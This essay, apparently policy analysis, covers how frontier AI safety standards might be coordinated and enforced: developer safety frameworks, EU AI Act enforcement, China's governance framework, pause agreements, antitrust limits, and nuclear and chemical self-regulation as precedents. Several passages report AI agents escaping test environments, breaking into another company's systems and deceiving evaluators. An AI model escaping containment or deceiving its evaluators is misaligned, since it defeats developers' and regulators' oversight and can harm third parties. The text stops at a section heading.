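In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The philosopher David Lewis built on this work in *Convention* (1969). A regular way of behaving is a convention, in his account, if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. A different rule would have worked as well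 if everyone had followed it. Precedent is enough to create these expectations, so no one has to promise anything.

A convention can still be hard to start. Suppose switching to a common format for test results takes a developer 3 units of effort and saves it 1 unit for every other developer that uses the format. Switching then loses the developer 1 unit if two others use the format, but gains it 2 units if five do. The format spreads by itself once enough developers have adopted it, but someone has to bring adoption to that point.

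Withholding a dangerous model is different because it invites free riding. If a developer loses 3 by withholding a model, it loses 3 however many others do the same. A duty of this kind cannot be a convention in Lewis's sense, because each developer would rather break it while the others comply.

### Many centres of authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that farmers, fishers and herders have often managed shared resources for generations without a central government or private owners in charge. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers take water in turn. The next farmer in line waits nearby and will notice if the one before takes too long, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Offenders usually paid a small fine at first and more if they kept breaking the rules.

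Ostrom later used the term polycentric governance for systems with many partly independent centres of decision-making. Each centre can try its own rules and copy those that work elsewhere. A bad rule does limited damage, and centres can act before everyone agrees.

Such a system works best if each centre gains something from its own efforts and can see how the others are doing. The users in Ostrom's long-lasting cases also punished one another, so these cases show that enforcement can be local, but not that it is unnecessary. Those users could also keep outsiders away from the resource, whereas a country that regulates AI cannot keep out the effects of a dangerous model that a developer releases elsewhere.

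### One large market

David Vogel, another political scientist, described the market route in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers had to meet them to sell in the country's largest car market. Federal law let other states adopt California's limits, and several did. Vogel called this the California effect. Companies that already meet a strict rule may want it to spread, because its spread puts their competitors at a disadvantage.

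The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the European version its name in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), an article she later expanded into a book. She identified five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread through the market:

- a large market that companies do not want to leave
- officials with the skill and power to enforce the rules
- a willingness to set stricter rules than other places
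- a target that cannot easily move away, such as consumers
- a product or practice that would be expensive to divide between markets

Apple's response to two EU rules shows why the last condition matters. The EU required phones to have a common charging port, and Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide in 2023 rather than make two versions. But when the EU required Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple allowed them only for users in the EU, because it could make that change in software.

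Suppose a developer earns 100, of which 20 comes from Europe, and following a European rule costs 5% of revenue in each market where the developer follows it. Following the rule everywhere costs 5. Following it only in Europe costs 1, plus the cost of running a separate version. The rule therefore spreads beyond Europe only if running a separate version costs more than 4.

Some parts of a safety standard are hard to divide by market. A developer that tests a model thoroughly for Europe can use the results everywhere, and it has no reason to train a second, untested model for other markets. Release dates are much easier to vary. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July. European rules may therefore spread testing around the world without stopping a developer from releasing a model elsewhere after it fails those tests.

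### Why internet standards enforce themselves

To connect to another computer, a computer first sends a short request. The second computer replies, and the first confirms that it received the reply. These messages contain numbers in fixed positions, set by rules that the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, publishes free of charge. The group has no power to punish anyone who ignores the rules, and it doesn't need any, because a computer that arranges the numbers differently gets no usable answer and cannot connect.

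The internet's protocols had some help from an enforcer at first. The US Defense Department ran the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, and required the computers on it to switch to them on 1 January 1983. But a rival set, the Open Systems Interconnection standards, later failed despite strong official support. National delegations had negotiated those standards through an international body, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy compatible equipment. Users stayed with the internet's protocols because they already worked and connected far more people.

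Internet networks are worse at following rules that mainly protect others. Since 2000, internet engineers have recommended that each network block outgoing traffic with a forged sender address, which attackers use to hide the source of an attack. Each network pays for its own filters, but the victims of these attacks are usually on other networks. Many networks still do not filter, and others continue to exchange traffic with them.

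Browser makers enforced another security rule that had no penalty of its own. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and browsers accept these only from issuers they trust. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. They could do this without a treaty because a few companies controlled the browsers almost everyone used.

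Cloud companies and app stores could play a similar role in AI by refusing models that had failed a test. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the largest cloud services and also develop AI models, so they would be judging themselves and their competitors. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own machines without going through either a cloud company or an app store.

### Whether safety brings its own reward

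An unsafe model works well for its buyers, so following a safety standard brings no reward as immediate as the internet connection that comes from following internet standards. It can still benefit the developer, because stolen weights hurt the company that trained the model, and businesses may avoid a supplier whose agents break into other companies' systems.

Whether such rewards are enough depends on how much of the harm the developer bears. Suppose a test costs $20 million, mostly through delay, and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, which reduces the expected harm by $100 million. If the developer would bear 10% of the damage, the test saves it only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to run it. If it would bear 30%, the test saves it $30 million, which is more than the test costs. Courts and insurers could therefore bring some safety rules closer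 to self-enforcing by making developers pay for more of the damage. This works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company could not pay for all of it.

### The developers' safety frameworks

The best evidence for a convention among developers is that they publish similar safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before a group of developers jointly pledged in Seoul to publish such documents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to adopt one. The practice spread from companies to governments, which roughly fits Ostrom's account of learning between centres.

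Mengesha (2026) finds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the three companies' frameworks share a basic design. Each has thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, tests meant to give early warning, and monitoring after release. The thresholds differ between companies. The table describes the versions in force at the end of 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
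|---|---|---|---|
| **Name of the thresholds** | Capability thresholds, linked to AI Safety Levels | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| **Lowest threshold for biological and chemical weapons** | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices with basic technical training | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
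| **Cyberattacks** | No formal threshold | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| **Manipulating people** | No threshold | Removed in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
| **Room to relax if competitors lack safeguards** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that could automate serious cyberattacks but could not help anyone make a weapon might therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI and Google without crossing a formal one at Anthropic. Even where their thresholds are worded similarly, each company runs its own tests and decides whether its model has crossed them.

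The exceptions tied to competitors' behavior matter more than the differences in thresholds. OpenAI added one in April 2025 under which it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's. Anthropic's exception applied if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

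On the internet, someone who breaks the rules loses their connection and everyone else carries on as before. But with these exceptions, a single careless developer could give the other three a reason to relax their safeguards. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but relaxing safeguards in retaliation mostly hurts the public. Mengesha agrees that the exceptions are transparent but considers them a relaxation of commitments.

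Mengesha also writes that the frameworks contain firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are missing. For Anthropic, Mengesha cites the 2023 version, which is out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

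The change can be defended by arguing that if one careful developer paused, the main effect would be to let less careful ones take the lead. In the terms used earlier, k may be greater than 1, so a developer loses by holding back alone. If so, convention alone was never likely to sustain the most demanding part of the frameworks. Developers still publish frameworks, which demands little of them, but they reserve the right to set aside the most burdensome requirements.

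### The EU's code and the first requests

The EU has the clearest chance of spreading a safety rule through its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of South Korea's reference point. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that developers can sign as a standard way to show that they comply. Those that do not sign must prove compliance in some other way.

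In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list either. The code therefore covered the three strongest American developers but none of the leading Chinese ones.

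The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in the EU, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The fine for refusing to provide information or access is up to 1% of revenue. But the unit that evaluates the models started with only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

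The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Before August, the Office had supervised developers mostly through cooperative discussions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be able to report what developers leave out.

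On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their agents' escapes from test environments, asking how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

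A month later, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps before the end of December (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Officially, the Commission had only asked for information. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts research activities, and the models were still being tested. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

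Three civil society groups want the Commission to go further. Their open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. The groups want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to fine developers or remove their models from the market.

### Whether European rules are spreading

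Chatham House says the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the EU's rules have turned away from strict regulation, worked through their own regional bodies, or sought closer ties with the United States or China. The EU has few frontier developers and makes few chips, so critics say it is regulating an industry in which it has little at stake. The EU's code is contested, non-binding and vulnerable to foreign political pressure.

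This argument is mostly about whether other governments copy the EU's laws. Bradford also described a second effect, in which companies follow European rules worldwide even if no other government adopts them. The evidence on that is more mixed. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained how its safety work fits the code shortly before enforcement began. But OpenAI had a safety framework long before the code existed, so the explanation may mainly describe existing practice in European terms.

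Incident reports are better evidence. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents to the AI Office, so the Act has led American companies to tell a foreign regulator about failures in their testing. The Act is binding, although Chatham House describes the code that accompanies it as non-binding. But nobody has shown that the EU has made a developer change or withhold a model outside Europe.

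The EU's market and strict rules count in its favour under Bradford's conditions. Its capacity to enforce those rules is still doubtful, and a developer can release a model at different times in different markets. The leading Chinese developers are under less pressure because many of their users run free copies of their models. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine or a ban could also lead to a trade dispute.

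### China names the same risks

China now describes the dangers of AI in terms closer to those American developers use. TC260, a committee that sets Chinese cybersecurity standards, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that it also names models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

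This overlap did not come from an agreement between the two countries. Chinese officials may have read American research or drawn the same lessons from the same incidents. Two weeks before the framework appeared, a senior official at the internet regulator warned about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems.

The duties have not converged in the same way. The framework asks developers to check safety during training, but it is guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe it. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the Chinese law scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can still use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public. Regulators can require security assessments before launch and inspect the training data and algorithms.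 Zhao notes that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service, which leaves a large gap because Chinese developers publish many of their best models.

If a Chinese developer's internal model broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did, the rules on public services might not apply because the developer had not offered the model to anyone. The framework does describe that danger. Lawyers in Europe are arguing over much the same gap in European law, and the American framework for testing before release is voluntary.

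China may tighten some of its rules for AI developers. A policy issued in May requires developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If other countries wrote similar requirements, developers could probably reuse some of their tests and documents, but each government would still have to decide whether to stop an agent that failed.

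### Coordinating before a crisis

Mengesha is mainly concerned with what happens after safeguards fail. The paper reviews developers' policies and compares them with arrangements in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, but has no dataset or experiment of its own. Mengesha concludes that the policies focus on preventing harm and leave a coordination gap, because no developer, cloud company or government knows how the others would respond after a failure.

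If an AI agent escapes from a developer and starts running on rented servers, the developer might expect the cloud company to shut the servers down at once. The cloud company might want proof first, and the police might want both companies to leave the servers running as evidence. Each plan makes sense alone, but the conflict between them would waste the first few hours.

Mengesha argues that markets will not close this gap by themselves. Preparation is partly a public good, so it invites free riding. Companies also prefer vague plans, because a published trigger limits what managers can do later. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players were too unsure how much would be enough.

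The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel writes a set of possible emergencies.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies file plans that say what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps or conflicts.
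4. The participants practise together and revise their plans after exercises and real incidents.

The authority could reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. A participant might also put up a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

Mengesha considers a single global system unrealistic while states distrust one another. Citing Ostrom, Mengesha suggests starting with a national registry, an arrangement between two friendly countries such as the United States and Britain, or a group of developers. These registries could have different rules, but their procedures should be compatible so that they could connect later. Some information would have to stay restricted, since a detailed emergency plan could help an attacker.

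Mengesha responds to the objection that nobody would enforce any of this by arguing that it is better to start with an imperfect system now than to wait for a perfect one, especially when institutions need practice. The paper's example is the International Health Regulations, which require countries to notify the World Health Organization of possible international health emergencies. Many countries have lagged behind their formal commitments, and Mengesha takes this as a reason to start building capacity early.

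That reply is convincing for emergencies in which everyone wants to stop the damage and mainly needs to know what the others will do. In the server example, each participant would probably follow a shared plan without the threat of punishment. The reply is less convincing when acting would be expensive, such as when a plan required a developer to withdraw its best-selling model. Bonds and government contracts could help, but they depend on a national authority willing to seize the bond or refuse the contract. Mengesha also warns that companies could file plans they don't intend to carry out, and that a full registry could make everyone feel safer than they are. In that case, the registry could be worse than having none.

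## Agreements among the leading developers

The leading developers might not need a government to seize bonds if they could hold one another to a standard. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the strongest models, so an agreement among just these three companies would cover the frontier until another developer caught up.

### What helps and what gets in the way

Three companies can rely on one another more easily than a large group can. If each is 90% likely to keep a promise, whatever the others do, there is a 73% chance that all three will keep it. With ten companies, the chance would be 35%. The developers also know more than any regulator about how their models fail, and they already write some technical standards together. Brookings mentions two, one for connecting models to outside tools and one for communication between AI agents. Both standards solve coordination problems, since a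 company that used its own protocol would mainly inconvenience its own customers.

The developers also share a reputation. People who hear about an escaped AI agent may not remember which company trained it, and a serious accident could bring strict rules for every developer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports an exit poll from that month's elections in which more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

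Developers have less reason to reach an agreement when being first brings large rewards. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and claims a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that held back for six months could lose customers and investors it might never win back.

Chinese developers could also use a pause to catch up. They had little reason to join in 2026, when China's state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts what rival companies may agree on, even when they all want an agreement.

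### What the developers promised in 2026

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would need an agreed trigger, a condition for ending it, and someone to settle disputes. It did not propose any of these in detail, so other developers had no specific terms to agree to.

In an open letter published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories. A day later there were more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers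 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped word the letter. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Endorsing it required little of the companies, because the letter asked for the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", in Nolan's words, and did not commit anyone to using them.

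Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains what the second might involve. If a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, for example, its developer would have to obtain agreed safety certifications before developing it further. Companies could also limit computation, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

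Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

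On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company could have all three and still release a model that had failed a test.

| | What it asks of the companies | Depends on rivals? | Position in December 2026 |
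|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's June offer** | Slow down or pause | Yes | Rivals have not met the condition |
| **Employees' letter** | Nothing directly | No | Two companies endorse it |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Admit outside assessors | No | Anthropic has hired Accenture; OpenAI has promised to follow |
| **Joint limits on progress** | Accept common limits | Yes | No public agreement |
| **White House accord** | Set up controls and audits | No | Dates for carrying it out, no penalties |

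None of these promises is legally enforceable as a safety duty. The contract with Accenture, a consulting firm, is the most concrete result. It is worth $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

Developers have been more willing to pause on their own after something went wrong. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that OpenAI stopped deploying an internal model in July after the model broke out of a closed test environment to post a result online. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. A company doesn't need permission from competitors to pause like this, and the pause protects it from further accidents of its own, but the company also decides when the pause ends.

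A pause that each company joins only if its rivals do could last longer and cover more models, but each company may wait for another to move first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

The developers do have a standing organisation through which they could negotiate terms. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks and helps fund outside research. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about software vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information helps every member defend itself, so the agreement needs little enforcement. The Forum does not license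 models or order its members to delay them, and the leading Chinese developers are not members.

### Which agreements competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", meaning that the companies' reasons don't matter. A coordinated pause could fall into this second group because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

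Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, which stop developing similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but much higher if the companies sign a contract with one another. They could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

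Binding promises, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause reliable, but they also make it legally dangerous because they would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but companies would bear the risk that it would not. Private plaintiffs who won could collect three times their damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

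Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit technical development. Companies can defend such an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

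A case about diesel cars shows which kinds of agreement between competitors the EU prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the others. The three had developed systems that clean exhaust gas with a liquid called AdBlue, and had agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their common design for the filler neck of the AdBlue tank. Similarly, AI developers could probably agree on a common format for test results. An AI pause would limit how far competitors develop their technology, as the carmakers' agreement did, although the pause would aim to reduce harm, whereas the carmakers' agreement increased pollution.

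The table gives the likely position for typical agreements, though the details of each would matter.

| Agreement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing technical details of attacks, flaws and incidents** | Low risk | Low risk |
| **Joint safety research and testing** | Usually lawful under the rule of reason | Usually lawful if companies remain free to compete |
| **A common test, with each company free to act on the result** | Usually lawful if the process is open and fair | Usually lawful under similar conditions |
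| **Exchanging release dates or training plans** | Risky, because it can help companies coordinate | Can be unlawful even without a further agreement |
| **Pauses ordered by a shared auditor** | Uncertain | Uncertain, and would probably need the Article 101 defence |
| **A direct agreement to delay or limit models** | Possibly illegal per se | Probably unlawful unless it meets the conditions for that defence |

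Companies can therefore cooperate on most of a standard's rule and test, but they run into trouble when they agree on the consequence.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei suggests in a footnote to his essay that some coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of competition law. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Koenig calls the exemption broad, while PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as narrow. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

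American competition officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the combination to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views and notes that the two agencies already have a template for guidance. In 2014 they stated that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law, although sharing a newly found flaw is quite different from agreeing on when to release a model.

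Clearer guidance would still help with joint testing. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and American Action Forum argues that this left companies uncertain about what was allowed. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that most of the damage is invisible because it consists of projects that companies never start. The Mercatus Center wants the agencies to presume that joint AI research is lawful if it is reasonably limited to activities such as testing and validation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives research ventures partial protection. It requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government of their plans face only single damages.

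The U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted a group of competition experts in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Almost none wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance or promptly answer questions about particular plans. One warned that industries have often written anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Felstead's preferred solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Companies would be following a legal order, so they would not need to agree among themselves. This would remove most of the legal problem, but the government would then be upholding the standard.

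### Whether safety rules protect the companies that write them

Critics of a coordinated slowdown think it would mostly benefit the companies proposing it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that leading developers could use safety concerns to shape regulation in their favour, as if brand-name drug makers designed an approval process too expensive for generics. The American Conservative argues that new companies could not afford to comply, and that open models may be the most serious long-term competition for Anthropic and OpenAI.

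A fixed cost is a greater burden on a small company. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 10% at one that earns $500 million.

The usual reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter burdens on developers not at the frontier. In October 2026 Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill based on a framework it had published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the bill, a federal judge could halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

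Such thresholds address the objection about cost better than the one about control. A limit on the most capable models would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up, so it could increase competition. But a private agreement that capped each company's computation near its current level would preserve the existing ranking, much as a cartel divides up a market. A rule requiring companies to be able to withdraw their models could also hurt open-weight developers, however small they are. These risks are greater if the leading companies write the rules.

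Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two American industries tried to regulate themselves after serious accidents, with very different results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants realised that another accident anywhere could end public support for all of them, and within nine months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

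INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, usually for about two weeks every two years. The teams compare the plant with the industry's best practice and rate it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but its president presents them to the heads of all the companies at a yearly meeting, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

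Rees found that this peer pressure worked partly because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. INPO had complained for years about the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its managers, and the top executives soon left.

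American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the end of the 1980s. The NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so this improvement does not show how much INPO achieved by itself.

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American chemical industry association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental principles that every member had to accept. Companies reported on their own progress, and in its early years the programme had no compulsory outside audits or meaningful penalties.

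Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and line of business. Members did not improve faster after joining, and they improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, a programme can attract companies that want the reputation it confers without making the improvements it calls for.

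Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates this conclusion. In one 2013 study, they estimated that Responsible Care raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16%. In another, they found that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. This may be because an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. By the same logic, a voluntary AI standard might do more to prevent theft of a company's model weights than to delay a profitable model that others could misuse.

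The leading AI developers have some of the nuclear operators' advantages. They are few, an accident at one could hurt the others, and embedded evaluators could do the work of INPO's inspectors. But most American nuclear operators in the 1980s sold electricity in separate regions, often as regulated monopolies, so they could share their best methods without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it sell better.

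The leading developers also have no equivalent of the NRC. The European Commission can fine them or restrict their models in the EU, but no American agency has general authority to stop an unsafe model before release. Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Those penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. Kahn reports that a former enforcement chief of FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, said some larger firms find its fines cheaper than following the rules.

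The FRONTIER Act could supply part of what is missing. It would require frontier developers to report incidents and submit to independent reviews, but it had not reached a vote as of September 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Even a strong American regulator would not cover Chinese developers. The nuclear industry partly solved this problem in 1989, when operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in response to Chernobyl. Its members inspect one another's plants across borders. However, the association cannot close a plant, so it relies on national regulators to act when a member ignores its advice.

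## How independent the standard can be of the developers it binds

An industry that inspects itself still needs an outside body that can act on the results. In frontier AI, that body would depend on the leading developers for much of its work, because they hold the models, employ most of the people who understand them and have far more money than any safety institute. But a standard can depend on developers in some ways and not in others, so it helps to ask of each proposal who writes the rule, who knows enough to test a model, who grants access to it, who pays, who employs the staff and who decides whether a developer has broken the rule.

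### How dependence arises

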